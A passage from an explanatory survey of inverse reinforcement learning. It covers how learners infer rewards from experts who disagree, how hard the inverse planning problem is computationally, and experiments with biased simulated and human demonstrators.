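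Rawat and Rust note that the best policy almost always picks a single action in each situation, yet people's choices look random to researchers. Economists explain this by assuming that people see things the researcher does not. If those unseen factors follow a particular standard distribution, the choice probabilities have the same exponential form as in noisy rationality. The same formula can therefore describe a doctor who often makes mistakes and a doctor who uses facts missing from the chart to make the best choice for every patient.

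Skill and circumstances cause a similar problem because they change what an action leads to. *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (2019) proves that two agents with the same reward function can have different optimal policies if their transition probabilities differ. In that case, no single set of demonstrations can teach the reward function to two learners who each interpret the demonstrations using their own transition probabilities.

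Knowing which doctor made each choice would help a little. If the same doctor treats similar patients differently, random error or missing information is a likely cause. If one doctor always operates and another never does, random error is unlikely to be the reason, but they could still differ in skill, circumstances, information or values.

### Two experts and an option nobody chose

Now suppose the experts disagree because their values differ. Each treatment provides some amount of survival and some amount of comfort. Expert A gives survival a weight of 0.8 and comfort 0.2, and expert B does the reverse.

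| Option | Survival | Comfort | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (operation) | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Y (drug) | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Z (combination) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| X for half the patients, Y for the rest | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Expert A chooses X and expert B chooses Y. A system that copies their pooled records picks X and Y equally often, which is worth 5 to each expert on average. Both experts would prefer Z to this mix, because Z is worth 6 to each of them, but neither demonstrated it.

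Inferring a single reward function from the pooled records gives a worse result. Suppose the learner assumes noisy rationality and a reward of w₁ per unit of survival and w₂ per unit of comfort, with the rationality constant absorbed into the weights. Let s = w₁ + w₂ and d = w₁ − w₂. For each pair of patients, one given X and one given Y, the probability of the recorded choices is

P(X) · P(Y) = 1 / (2 cosh(5d) + eˢ)².

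Cosh is smallest at zero, so the best fit has d = 0, which makes the weights equal. The other term, eˢ, shrinks towards zero as s falls, so the fit keeps improving as both weights go to minus infinity. When both weights are zero, the model predicts Z for a third of patients. This falls to 6 per cent when both are −1, and to less than 1 per cent when both are −2. Since nobody chose Z, which provides the most survival and comfort in total, the learner infers that both are bad.

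The usual fitting procedure gives the same result. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the weights by comparing the average amount of each good in the records with the average that the model predicts. The records contain 5 of each. If the weights are equal and the model gives Z a probability p, it predicts 5 + p of each, so the rule lowers both weights. It keeps lowering them because p is never exactly zero.

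If an obsolete treatment that provides 1 unit of survival and 1 of comfort were added to the options, it would be worth 1 to each expert, so both would rank it last. With both weights at −1, the learner would choose it more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

Two simple repairs don't help much. If the learner's weights can't be negative, the best fit sets both to zero, so all the treatments score the same, including the obsolete one. If the learner scores each treatment separately instead of adding up the goods, it can fit the records by giving X and Y equal scores and Z a much lower one. But this still ranks Z last, and it provides no way to score a new treatment.

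If the records show who made each choice, the learner can fit a separate reward function for each expert. Let A's weights be a for survival and 1 − a for comfort, with neither below zero. Since A prefers X to Z, 10a must be at least 6, so a is at least 0.6. By the same reasoning, B's weight on survival is at most 0.4. For any weights in these ranges, Z is worth 6 and the even mixture of X and Y is worth 5. So the learner can infer that both experts would prefer Z to the mixture without knowing their exact weights.

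This argument assumes that more survival or comfort is never bad. Anyone who assumes that knows, without looking at the records, that 6 of each good is at least as good as 5 of each. The names matter because they let the learner keep this assumption and still explain what the doctors did. Even with the names, the learner can't determine, for example, exactly how much A loses by moving from X to Z. The loss is 10a − 6 points, which could be anything from 0 to 4.

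Even when each judgement is labelled with the expert's name, a learner can mistake a difference in values for unreliability. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) analyses a model in which several experts compare pairs of options. The probability that expert k prefers option i to option j is σ(αₖ(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)), where σ is an increasing function from 0 to 1 and αₖ measures how far to trust the expert. A negative αₖ describes someone who usually picks the worse option. The probabilities depend only on the product of αₖ and the reward difference, so reversing the sign of every αₖ and of the whole reward function leaves them unchanged. In the hospital, A ranks the treatments X, Z, Y and B ranks them in the reverse order. Both doctors know exactly what they want, but the model can fit their rankings by giving either doctor a positive α and the other a negative one, which treats the second doctor as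 reliably wrong.

### Teachers who nearly agree

Pooling works better when experts differ only slightly. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2020) assume that each teacher acts optimally for their own reward weights, which equal a common set of weights plus independent random noise. They motivate this model with an analogy from the philosopher John Rawls, who suggested that people share a moral grammar but apply it imperfectly, as speakers do with the rules of their language.

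The paper compares algorithms with the uniform mixture, which picks a teacher at random and follows that teacher's policy throughout. IRL algorithms that match the demonstrations' average feature totals, like Abbeel and Ng's, do about as well as this mixture under the common reward function. The proof requires many teachers. With two features, a discount factor of 0.9, a permitted error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the stated bound is about 5.3 million. Fewer may be enough in practice, and the paper mentions an earlier project that collected moral judgements from 1.3 million people.

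The uniform mixture is close to optimal when the noise is small. With d features and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each weight, the expected loss compared with the best policy is at most a constant times dσ. Adding more teachers doesn't eliminate this loss, because some of them always follow policies that are wrong by the common standard.

Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can do better than the uniform mixture, even with infinite data. Their proof uses a choice between three actions. One provides half a unit of each of two goods. Each of the others provides a whole unit of one good and takes away a little of the other. The common reward function weights the goods equally, so the balanced action is best. But noise in the teachers' weights pushes many of them towards one of the other two, and the proof sets the amount taken away so that exactly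 a third of the teachers choose each action. Adding two more goods gives a second case in which the teachers divide in the same way but a different action is best, so nobody could tell the two cases apart by watching the teachers.

The hospital's experts fit this description if we treat them as noisy versions of someone who weights survival and comfort equally. Z is then the right answer, because it is worth 6 under the common reward function, while X, Y and the mixture are worth 5. An algorithm that reproduces the average totals in the records would still return the mixture. Noothigattu and colleagues find a way to recover the best action in problems with a single state, when the data allow it and some further strict assumptions hold.

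All of this depends on knowing that the disagreement is noise around a common standard. According to the paper, the combined policy may not represent coherent behaviour if people's reward functions differ greatly. Treating A and B as imperfect copies of a moderate also takes a position on their dispute that either could reasonably object to.

### When several experts reduce the ambiguity

Experts who share a reward function but behave differently can reveal more about it than one expert could. In the previous section, the learner could not tell from a commuter's behaviour whether she had certain extra rewards, because they cancelled out at her discount factor. They would not cancel out for a second commuter with the same reward function but a different discount factor. If the learner knows both discount factors, it can use the second commuter's choices to tell whether the two commuters have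 the extra rewards.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when this succeeds. They assume that the experts are noisily rational and differ only in their discount factors or transition probabilities. One expert's policy is compatible with any assignment of values to states, because for every such assignment v there is a reward function that fits:

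r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and λ sets how random the expert's choices are. A second expert gives another expression for the same r. Setting the two equal produces a system of linear equations in the unknown values v¹ and v². For each action a, its matrix has a block of rows

( I − γ₁T¹ₐ    −(I − γ₂T²ₐ) ),

and the two experts together determine the reward function, up to an added constant, exactly when the whole matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. Here |S| is the number of states, and the missing 1 corresponds to the added constant, which no behaviour can reveal.

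The condition is easy to check if the transition probabilities are exactly right, but rank is very sensitive to small errors, so Rolland and colleagues give a separate version for estimated probabilities. They also prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward function if part of the state evolves regardless of what anyone does or what else happens, as the weather does in many models. A farmer who loves rain and a farmer who hates it may plant the same crops, because neither can affect the rain. This ambiguity is often harmless. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which a reward function that fits two experts leads to optimal behaviour in a new environment, even if it isn't the true one.

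Another approach uses differences in skill between experts. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) assume that one expert is optimal and that the others share the same reward function, each losing no more than a known amount of value. Kim and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, also assume known limits on this loss but don't require an optimal expert.

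Suppose again that an optimal commuter always takes the back road. Her choice doesn't show how much worse the motorway is for her. If another driver with the same preferences always takes the motorway and is known to lose at most 2 points a day by doing so, the motorway is at most 2 points worse. Poiani and colleagues prove that each additional expert adds constraints of this kind, but only on actions that expert takes and the optimal expert does not. An expert adds nothing if they behave exactly like the optimal one, or if the limit on their losses is so loose that any behaviour would meet it. The most useful additional experts therefore behave very differently from the best one but do almost as well.

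Both methods require knowing that the experts share the same values. If the hospital took A to be optimal and declared that B loses at most 2 points, the learner would infer that X beats Y by no more than 2. In fact, X beats Y by 6 for A and loses to it by 6 for B. The equations of Rolland and colleagues might give some warning. With more than two actions, there are more equations than unknowns, so experts with different reward functions will often produce equations with no solution. That would show that an assumption was wrong, but not whether the mistake was about the experts' values or their circumstances.

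### Keeping conflicting experts apart

Several methods from 2026 assume that experts really want different things. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues, 2026) studies imitation of experts who weigh several objectives differently. It assumes that each expert's policy is on the Pareto front, meaning that no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another.

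Copying pooled data from experts who disagree can provably produce a policy far from the Pareto front. In one construction, another policy beats the copy on every objective by a third of the largest total reward possible, however much data there is. Another example is a driving dataset in which one expert cares about speed and the other about safety. A system that learns from both together drives fast in some situations and cautiously in others, in a way that serves neither aim well.

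Training a separate copy of each expert avoids this, but it wastes data because the experts often agree. The proposed algorithm finds every state in which two experts took different actions and removes those states from the common pool. It then trains one policy per expert on that expert's own records and the common pool. Sharing data makes sense because experts on the front can have a lot in common. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that if two neighbouring policies on the front differ in k states, changing the action in one state at a time can turn one policy into the other without leaving the front.

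The guaranteed error for expert ℓ is proportional to

C · (states where all agree) / N + (states where some differ) / N_ℓ,

where N is the total number of records and N_ℓ is the number from expert ℓ. The factor C is 1 if all the experts visit the shared states equally often, and grows if expert ℓ often visits states that the others rarely see. Suppose there are 1,000 states, experts agree in 980 of them, and ten experts supply 1,000 records each. With C = 1, the bound is 980/10,000 + 20/1,000 = 0.118, compared with 1 for a policy trained on one expert's records alone. The paper also gives a matching lower bound for two experts. In the worst case, no algorithm that must return a policy for each of them can improve on these two terms by more than a constant factor. So large amounts of shared data cannot replace records of what each expert does where they disagree.

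Simulations in three small environments matched the theory. The pooled copy never reached the front, separate copies reached it slowly, and the new algorithm reached it with less data. A version for continuous problems was also tested on a simulated drone, with one expert optimising speed and the other energy use, but that version has no guarantee.

The main algorithm requires each record to be labelled with the expert who produced it, although an appendix extends it to unlabelled data. It also requires every expert to be on the front. If a doctor were simply mistaken, it would learn a separate policy for her that repeated her mistakes. The algorithm only imitates, so in the hospital, where the experts disagree about the only decision, it would return X for A and Y for B, but never Z.

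### Shared limits and several answers

Some researchers try to infer conflicting goals from demonstrations when nobody has recorded who gave each one. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) groups similar demonstrations and uses the groups as a starting point for fitting several reward functions. Shah and colleagues add that people with different preferences may obey the same hard constraints. For example, they hope to model cancer patients who differ in how much discomfort they would accept for longer survival but share the same limits on toxicity.

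The algorithm alternates between estimating the probability that each record came from each type of expert and adjusting each type's reward weights. It then checks the states that nobody visited, and marks one as forbidden if ruling it out makes the records sufficiently more probable. The test used a small grid with ten simulated paths by a traveller who liked grass and ten by a traveller who liked rocks, both of whom had to avoid water. The algorithm recovered each traveller's main preference and marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some harmless squares that neither traveller had visited.

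In the hospital, an algorithm of this kind could make that mistake and conclude that Z, the only compromise, is forbidden. With A's true weights and a rationality constant of 1, the noisy-rationality model predicts that A chooses X 88 per cent of the time and Z 12 per cent of the time. Treating Z as forbidden raises the predicted probability of X above 99 per cent, which fits A's records much better. The same is true for B.

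The user must also specify the number of expert types. With too few, the algorithm may merge different preferences into one distorted reward function, and with too many, it may split one type into several. In 50 simulations with two real types, allowing for both raised the average share of forbidden squares the algorithm found from 93.5 to 95.5 per cent. This gain is small compared with the variation between runs, so success at finding shared constraints is weak evidence that the algorithm has separated people's values correctly.

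Returning several answers can avoid some disagreements. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, consider a learner that knows a finite list of possible reward functions but not which one applies. They score the learner by the best of its k answers and compare that score with the average value of a single answer from the demonstrator, who can be arbitrarily bad.

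Suppose that only one of two answers is correct, and that the demonstrator gives it with probability 1/2 + 2ε, slightly more than half the time. A learner that must return one answer needs a number of demonstrations proportional to 1/ε² to find out which is more common, whereas a learner that can return two answers can give both. More generally, Chakraborty and Ma prove that allowing two or more answers reduces the worst-case number of demonstrations from the order of 1/ε² to the order of 1/ε. For ε = 0.01, this is a reduction from 10,000 to 100, ignoring constants and the size of the list of answers.

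A stricter test requires the learner to match the demonstrator under every reward function on the list at once. The improvement from 1/ε² to 1/ε still holds. Allowing still more answers reduces the effect of the list's length in the ordinary test, but does not always do so in the stricter one.

If A and B can each choose their own treatment, offering both X and Y is better than offering Z, because each of them gets 8 points. But someone has to recognise the best answer on the list, and the list has to include reward functions close to what people want. If the hospital must adopt one treatment for everyone, it still has to choose between the options, however many are listed.

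### How much each expert counts

X, Y and Z are all on the Pareto front, since moving from any one of them to another makes A or B worse off. To choose between them, the hospital could weight A's values by λ and B's by 1 − λ, and add them. X then scores 2 + 6λ, Y scores 8 − 6λ and Z scores 6. Z scores highest if λ is between 1/3 and 2/3, X if λ is higher, and Y if it is lower. The demonstrations show what A and B each want but give no information about λ.

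Copying the pooled records effectively weights each expert's values by how many records they contributed. If A treated three times as many patients as B, the copied policy would give X to three quarters of patients, which is worth 6.5 to A and 3.5 to B. A might have treated more patients because she worked longer shifts, which is no reason to give her values more weight.

Whether setting λ to 1/2 is neutral depends on the units of each expert's rewards. Tripling all of A's rewards doesn't change which treatment she prefers, but it raises the combined score of X to 13 and that of Z to 12, so X now wins. Behaviour doesn't determine these units, because a model of noisy rationality cannot separate how much A cares from how rarely she makes mistakes. This is harmless when the learner serves only one person's values, but a hospital that needs one treatment has to decide how much each view counts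 in some other way, such as a vote, discussion, or asking the patients.

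## Theory: the cost of solving the planning problem inside the inference problem

A learner may be unable to infer what a demonstrator wants even when there is only one demonstrator, who has a single set of values and never makes a mistake. To test whether a goal explains a recorded plan, the learner has to know which plan is best for that goal, and finding it can take more trials or more computation than is feasible.

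### The loop

Most IRL algorithms propose a reward function, solve the forward problem for it, compare the result with the demonstrations, revise the reward function and repeat. *On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization* (Bulut and Ralphs, 2021) works through a small example. A plan consists of two whole numbers, which we can think of as the hours a clinic gives to check-ups and to operations. The recorded plan is (0, 3), meaning no check-ups and three hours of operations. The learner starts from a rough estimate that an hour of check-ups is worth 2 points and an hour of operations −1. It then looks for the scores closest to this estimate that make the recorded plan the best one available.

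| Round | Proposed scores | Best plan for those scores | Its total | Total for the recorded plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and −1 | (3, 0) | 6 | −3 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | (3, 1) | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 and 0.6 | (3, 1) | 1.8 | 1.8 |

After each round, the learner adds a rule that the plan it found must not beat the recorded one. It then proposes the closest scores that obey all the rules so far. In round 3 no plan beats the recorded one, so the learner stops.

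Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same loop for sequences of actions, as a game between a policy π and a reward function f:

min over π, max over f, of J(π_E, f) − J(π, f).

Here J(π, f) is the value of π under f, and π_E is the expert's policy. One part of the algorithm picks a reward function that makes the expert's value exceed the learner's by as much as possible. The other part solves the forward problem. Some algorithms plan for the latest reward function and others for the average of all reward functions so far, but both solve a full planning problem in every round. The old plan often helps little after the reward function changes, because changing the reward in one state changes the value of every state that can lead to it.

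### A tree with a billion end points

Swamy and colleagues prove that when the learner has to find good policies by trial and error, the number of interactions the loop needs can grow exponentially with the horizon T, the number of decisions in a row. For some problems, both kinds of algorithm need a number of interactions that grows at least in proportion to |A|ᵀ, where |A| is the number of actions, even to find a policy that falls short of the expert by less than half of the best achievable value.

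The proof uses a tree of left-or-right decisions. With 30 decisions, the tree has 2³⁰ end points, or about 1.07 billion. One end point gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. The expert always goes left, which leads to the rewarded end point. Each candidate reward function puts the reward at a different end point. The learner can find out an end point's reward only by going there, and it gets no sign along the way of whether it is getting closer. On average it has to try about half of the end points, or 537 million, which takes about six days at 1,000 trials a second. The next revision of the reward function may then move the reward, and the learner would have to search again. With 40 decisions, each search would take about 17 years.

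A learner that copies the expert solves this problem immediately by going left 30 times. Swamy and colleagues find it counter-intuitive that IRL turns the relatively easy problem of imitation into a hard one that it has to solve repeatedly. Their theorem therefore applies only to algorithms that ignore where the expert went when they plan. It also measures difficulty in trials, not computation. A planner with a complete map could work backwards from the rewarded end point, but a map of this tree would contain more than two billion states.

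### Restarting from states the expert visited

As a remedy, Swamy and colleagues propose letting the learner start its trials from states on the expert's path. In the tree, it starts at the expert's last decision, tries left and right, and finds that left leads to the reward. It then starts one decision earlier, tries both directions, and finishes with the step it has already learned. Working back through all 30 decisions takes 60 trials.

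For problems in general, Swamy and colleagues prove that learning one decision in this way takes a number of interactions that grows no faster than

log(|Π||F| / δ) · T³|A|² / ε²,

where |Π| and |F| are the numbers of candidate policies and reward functions, ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted chance of failure. There are T decisions to learn. In the tree, going from 30 decisions to 60 multiplies the total bound by at most 32, but it multiplies the number of end points by about a billion.

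The disadvantage is that the learner practises in states it may not reach on its own. If its average error during practice is ε, the final policy can lose as much as εT² compared with the expert over T steps, whereas the loss from standard IRL grows only in proportion to T. Suppose a wrong first step sends the learner over a cliff, after which it loses a point at every step. With 30 steps and a 3 per cent chance of this mistake, it loses about 0.9 points on average. But the first step is only one of the 30 it practises, and it does the others perfectly, so its average error during practice is only 0.001.

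Plain imitation can do equally badly in the worst case, but restarts help when the learner can recover from a mistake or prepare for one. In another example from Swamy and colleagues, the learner moves along three rows and must avoid the bottom one, while the expert always stays in the middle. If the learner tends to slip down a row on its second step, it can learn from practice runs to move up on its first, and it then does as well as the expert. A learner that only copied the expert would stay in the middle, slip into the bottom row, and lose points from then on.

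Swamy and colleagues also tried mixing restarts with ordinary trials. On four of five simulated tasks, their algorithms found good policies much faster than a strong version of standard IRL. Restarting half the time worked best for locomotion, and restarting every time worked best in mazes, where exploration is hardest. But these methods require a simulator that can start from any chosen state. In the real world, we can't start a robot halfway through a backflip or return a patient to an earlier day of an illness.

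Restarts help only if the expert visits good states. Suppose another end point in the tree is worth 10 points and the expert doesn't know about it. The 60 trials reach only the expert's end point and the 30 that involve exactly one right turn. If the better end point is not among them, the learner will go left 30 times and score 1 point, just like the expert. This is consistent with the guarantee, which compares the learner with the expert and not with the best possible policy.

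If the learner had the true reward function, restarting from recorded situations could help it improve on an expert who gets into the right situations but then makes poor choices, such as a doctor who orders the right tests and misreads them. When the best policy is unknown, however, nobody can say whether it passes through the recorded situations. For example, a government has no records of the situations that an untried policy would create.

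### Pessimism about what nobody tried

Besides restarts, a learner can save trials by giving low values to actions outside its data, as *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proposes. In the tree, the expert's recordings contain no right turns, so the learner gives every right turn the lowest possible value and goes left without searching.

A simpler method is to add the expert's recordings to the learner's own experience and label them with high rewards. On four simulated control tasks, this method reached 90 per cent of the expert's performance in 140 to 299 rounds. Without the recordings, the same algorithm reached that level on only one task, after 331 rounds. But Wu and colleagues point out that the learner would still try every path in the tree before concluding that the others give no reward.

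Pessimism is sensible if the aim is to match the expert, because the recorded actions are enough to do that, but it works badly when nobody has tried the best option. In the hospital from the previous section, a pessimistic learner would avoid the combined treatment Z because neither doctor chose it.

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, apply pessimism to the reward function itself. They subtract a penalty from each estimated reward, and the penalty is generally larger where there is less data. With high probability, the resulting estimate never exceeds the reward it stands for. Without the penalty, a planner would tend to choose actions whose rewards are overestimated, because it selects for high estimated reward.

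They also show how good a plan based on such an estimate must be. Suppose there is some policy within ε̄ of the best, and the estimate gets that policy's value right to within ε. If the planner comes within ε′ of the best policy for the estimated rewards, it loses at most

ε + ε′ + 2ε̄

under the true ones. An optimal demonstrator supplies a policy with ε̄ = 0. If the best policy that the records cover falls 4 points short, the guarantee allows a loss of 8 points even when the estimate is accurate for that policy and the planner is perfect.

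### Proving that a plan is the best one

Bulut and Ralphs compare the forward and inverse problems by asking what it takes to prove an answer. A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Can a van make these 40 deliveries in under 100 kilometres?" is in NP, because a suitable route proves the "yes". A question is in coNP if every "no" has such a proof. "Is every route at least 100 kilometres long?" is in coNP, because one shorter route proves the "no". Proving a "yes" to that question might require ruling out every route. A question is complete for a class if it is at least as hard as any other question in the class. Most experts believe that no fast method exists for complete questions of either kind, but nobody has proved it.

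In Bulut and Ralphs, the forward problem is to choose the best plan when some of the quantities must be whole numbers, as in the clinic. Deciding whether any plan scores at least a given amount is NP-complete, and a plan that does so proves that the answer is yes. The matching question for the inverse problem is whether any scores within a given distance of the original estimate make the recorded plan the best, and it is coNP-complete. A proposed set of scores is not a proof by itself, because it must still be shown that no other plan does better under those scores.

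A "no" answer is easier to prove. In the clinic example, suppose the question is whether the learner could explain the recorded plan without changing either of its estimates by more than 1.5 points. An hour of check-ups would then be worth at least 0.5, and an hour of operations at most 0.5. Within these limits, the plan (3, 1) always beats the recorded plan by at least half a point, so this one plan is enough to prove that the answer is no. Bulut and Ralphs show that such a proof never needs more than n + 1 plans, where n is the number of quantities in a plan.

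The classes swap if the question is whether a value is a limit that no solution can beat. If the question is whether a value is exactly the best possible, both problems are in the same class, so neither is harder than the other in every respect. A learner can solve the inverse problem by solving the forward problem a reasonable number of times, and Ahuja and Orlin showed earlier that the inverse problem is easy whenever the forward problem is easy for every set of scores. This holds when the unknowns are the scores. Bulut and Ralphs cite a problem of placing a central facility where the unknowns are part of the constraints, and the forward problem is easy but the inverse problem is hard.

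These are worst-case results, and many large planning problems turn out to be manageable. The coNP-completeness proof also relies on allowing a recorded plan that violates the constraints, which a real demonstration would not do. But even with a real demonstration, accepting a goal because the expert's plan is optimal for it requires showing that no better plan was possible, and nobody has shown this when the optimum is unknown.

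### When the states fit in a table

These results seem to conflict with others that make IRL look easy. When someone can list all the states, Ng and Russell's condition is a set of linear inequalities that a computer can solve quickly. Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL for such problems is "not much harder than standard RL" (reinforcement learning, the usual way of learning a good policy for a known reward function).

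One reason is that, for an optimal expert, it is possible to write down suitable reward functions without any planning. Zhao and colleagues restate Ng and Russell's result as a formula. Choose any number V(s) for each state at each step, and any penalty A(s, a) of zero or more for each action the expert never takes there. Then set

r(s, a) = V(s) − Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − A(s, a),

where the sum runs over the states s′ that could come next, V is zero after the last step, and the penalty is zero for the expert's own actions. A person who follows the expert from state s collects exactly V(s) on average, and every departure costs the chosen penalty. The expert is therefore optimal by construction.

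Zhao and colleagues bound the number of episodes a learner needs when it has to estimate the transition probabilities and the expert's policy from recordings. With full recordings of the expert, it needs at most of the order of H³S²/ε² episodes, where H is the number of steps, S is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. If the learner can explore and ask what the expert would do, and wants an estimate that is accurate for every policy, the bound is of the order of H⁴S²A/ε², where A is the number of actions. The bound for recordings resembles the one for ordinary reinforcement learning, except for one factor of S that comes from estimating every feasible reward function at once.

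Both sets of results are correct, but they measure the size of a problem differently. Zhao and colleagues count states, while Bulut and Ralphs use the length of the problem's description. A patient's chart with 30 yes-or-no facts has a short description but 2³⁰ possible states. Each additional fact doubles the number of states and so quadruples a bound that scales with S². Each additional decision in the tree has the same effect, because it doubles the number of places a plan can lead. An algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states can therefore still be exponential in the horizon.

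Allowing any reward function also makes the inverse problem easier. In the tree, a reward of 1 for every left turn makes the expert optimal and takes one line to write down. But this is the greedy explanation from the section on mistaken demonstrators, and it would keep a machine going left after the good end point had moved. To get a goal that is still useful in a new situation, the learner has to consider only rewards for outcomes. Checking whether such a reward explains the behaviour then requires working out which actions lead to the best outcomes.

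### Several decision-makers

When several people affect each other, the best action for each depends on what the others do. A driver may take a slow back road because everyone else is on the motorway, so her choice is weak evidence of which road she would prefer if both were empty. The forward problem is then to find an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody could do better by changing only their own actions.

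In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2018) avoid searching for an equilibrium under each candidate set of preferences. They assume that preferences depend on known features of the outcome, such as travel time and distance. They measure regret, which in a game is the most a player could gain by changing only their own behaviour, and require the predicted behaviour to have no more regret than the observed behaviour under every weighting of the features. These constraints are convex, so standard methods can handle them efficiently.

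Even regret is hard to measure, because a driver with 10 routes could respond to 10 different recommendations in 10¹⁰ ways, which is too many to check. Waugh and colleagues instead check only the 90 changes that replace one particular route with another. They prove that this underestimates the full regret by at most a factor of 10, the number of routes. They tested the method on a simulated routing game and on data about hotel chains entering markets in Texas. Their guarantee, like those for a single demonstrator, is relative to what people did. The players would not prefer their actual behaviour to the prediction, but both may be far from the best the group could achieve.

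*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) finds that inference can be easier when people make mistakes. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds, as when a shop sets prices and a customer decides what to buy. The leader wants to learn the follower's preferences by trying different strategies. If the follower is perfectly rational, each response shows only which option was best, and earlier studies found that the number of trials can grow exponentially with the size of the game. Kuleshov and Schrijvers showed that computing players' preferences from equilibrium behaviour is NP-hard in general.

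A follower who is only noisily rational gives more away, because the frequency of each mistake shows how much it costs. Suppose that one option is always worth 1 to the follower and another is always worth 0.9. A perfectly rational follower, like the commuter who always takes the back road, would not reveal how much worse the other option is. With a rationality constant of 7.6, a value that Wu and colleagues take from experiments on people, the follower takes the worse option 32 per cent of the time. The leader can then calculate the difference in value as

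ln(0.68 / 0.32) / 7.6 ≈ 0.1.

A follower's mistakes can matter a great deal to the leader. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the leader has two strategies. The first earns the leader 0.9 points if the follower chooses the better option and 100 if the follower chooses the worse one. The second earns 1.1 and −99, so it is preferable if the follower always chooses the better option. But the follower in the example is noisy and sometimes chooses the worse one, so the first strategy averages about 32 points and the second about −31.

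If the leader can see the follower's exact probabilities, Wu and colleagues prove that it needs only as many trials as it has actions, however many options the follower has. These trials reveal all the differences between the follower's options. If the leader sees only individual choices, the number of trials grows in proportion to

m log(mn / δ) / (ρε²),

where m and n are the numbers of actions for the leader and the follower, ε and δ are the permitted error and chance of failure, and ρ is typically of the order of 1/n. This is far better than exponential growth.

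But the improvement depends on the noise having the assumed form. If the follower's mistakes come from a false belief, the same calculation will give a precise but wrong answer, as it did for the doctor who underestimated how often a treatment works. The leader can also choose its own trials, whereas a learner that reads hospital charts is limited to the situations that came up.

### Errors in the learner's own planner

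When exact planning takes too much computation, designers use an approximate planner instead. The loop then compares the demonstrations with plans that are not the best for the proposed reward function. Because it cannot separate planner errors from errors in the reward function, it changes the rewards even when the planner is at fault.

Suppose a doctor gives patients a treatment that causes 1 point of discomfort in each of two weeks and leads to a recovery worth 10 points in the third. The learner's planner looks only two weeks ahead. Under the true reward function, it counts 2 points of discomfort and no benefit, so it recommends no treatment. The smallest change to the reward function that makes the planner's output match the doctor's records is to remove the penalty for discomfort. If a painless treatment becomes available with the same benefit but a separate half-point drawback, the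 learner will stay with the painful one, even though the painless treatment is worth 9.5 points by the doctor's own values and the painful one 8.

With an approximate planner, the learner can also accept a reward function that it should reject. In round 2 of the clinic example, the scores were 0.5 for each kind of session, and solving the forward problem produced a better plan, (3, 1). If the planner had missed it, the loop would have stopped and returned equal values for check-ups and operations. A better planner using those scores would later choose (3, 1), giving up two hours of operations for three hours of check-ups, an exchange the clinic could have made but didn't.

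Errors of this kind do less harm if the aim is only to match the expert. Swamy and colleagues prove that the learner only needs to do about as well as the expert under each proposed reward function, rather than find the best policy for it. The resulting policy can be good even though the reward functions shouldn't be read as a description of what the expert wants.

The errors could cancel out if the demonstrator planned in the same limited way. If the doctor also looked only two weeks ahead, the learner would correctly infer from her decision to treat that she didn't mind the discomfort. To rely on this, a designer has to know how the demonstrator's planning falls short. When neither the demonstrator nor the learner can solve the planning problem, they will usually fall short in different ways, and the learner will treat the difference as part of what the demonstrator wants.

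## Experiments with simulated and human demonstrators

The theorems describe the worst case when a learner has the wrong model of a demonstrator, while experiments can show what happens with more ordinary mistakes. In most of the studies below, the experimenters knew the true reward function, so they could measure how far the learner was from it. Some also used it to help the learner, for example by ranking the demonstrations or picking the best of several training runs. When the optimum is unknown, nobody can measure the error this way, and a success in these experiments is relevant only if people could get the information it relied on from another source.

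### Demonstrators with false beliefs

Hong and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the error in an inferred reward stays in proportion to the error in the model of the person. They then tested whether this holds for natural biases by simulating a traveller in three small mazes of 8 by 4 squares. The goal was worth 3 points, a nearer stopping place was worth 1, and lava squares trapped the traveller and were worth nothing. On 30 per cent of moves, the traveller slipped in a direction she hadn't chosen. The learning algorithm was given everything except the value of the goal, and it modelled the traveller as noisily rational.

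Some of the simulated travellers underestimated the chance of slipping, so they risked the route past the lava. A learner that assumes they know the real risk will tend to infer too high a value for the goal. Other travellers gave too little weight to later rewards and stopped at the nearer place, which makes the goal look less valuable than it is. In all three mazes, a small gap between the traveller's behaviour and the learner's model led to only a small error in the inferred value.

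Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observations of a simulated pilot, who either misjudged the engines' power or had stopped training early.

Ten people then played a version with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before they moved far enough sideways to reach an off-centre pad. A learner that assumes they are skilled pilots could infer that they were aiming for the place where they crashed. Hong and colleagues trained a single policy to copy all ten people and used it as the demonstrator. They gave the learner a series of assumed models of the demonstrator, ranging from near-perfect flying to the copy itself. The closer the assumed model was to the copy, the smaller the error in the inferred pad position.

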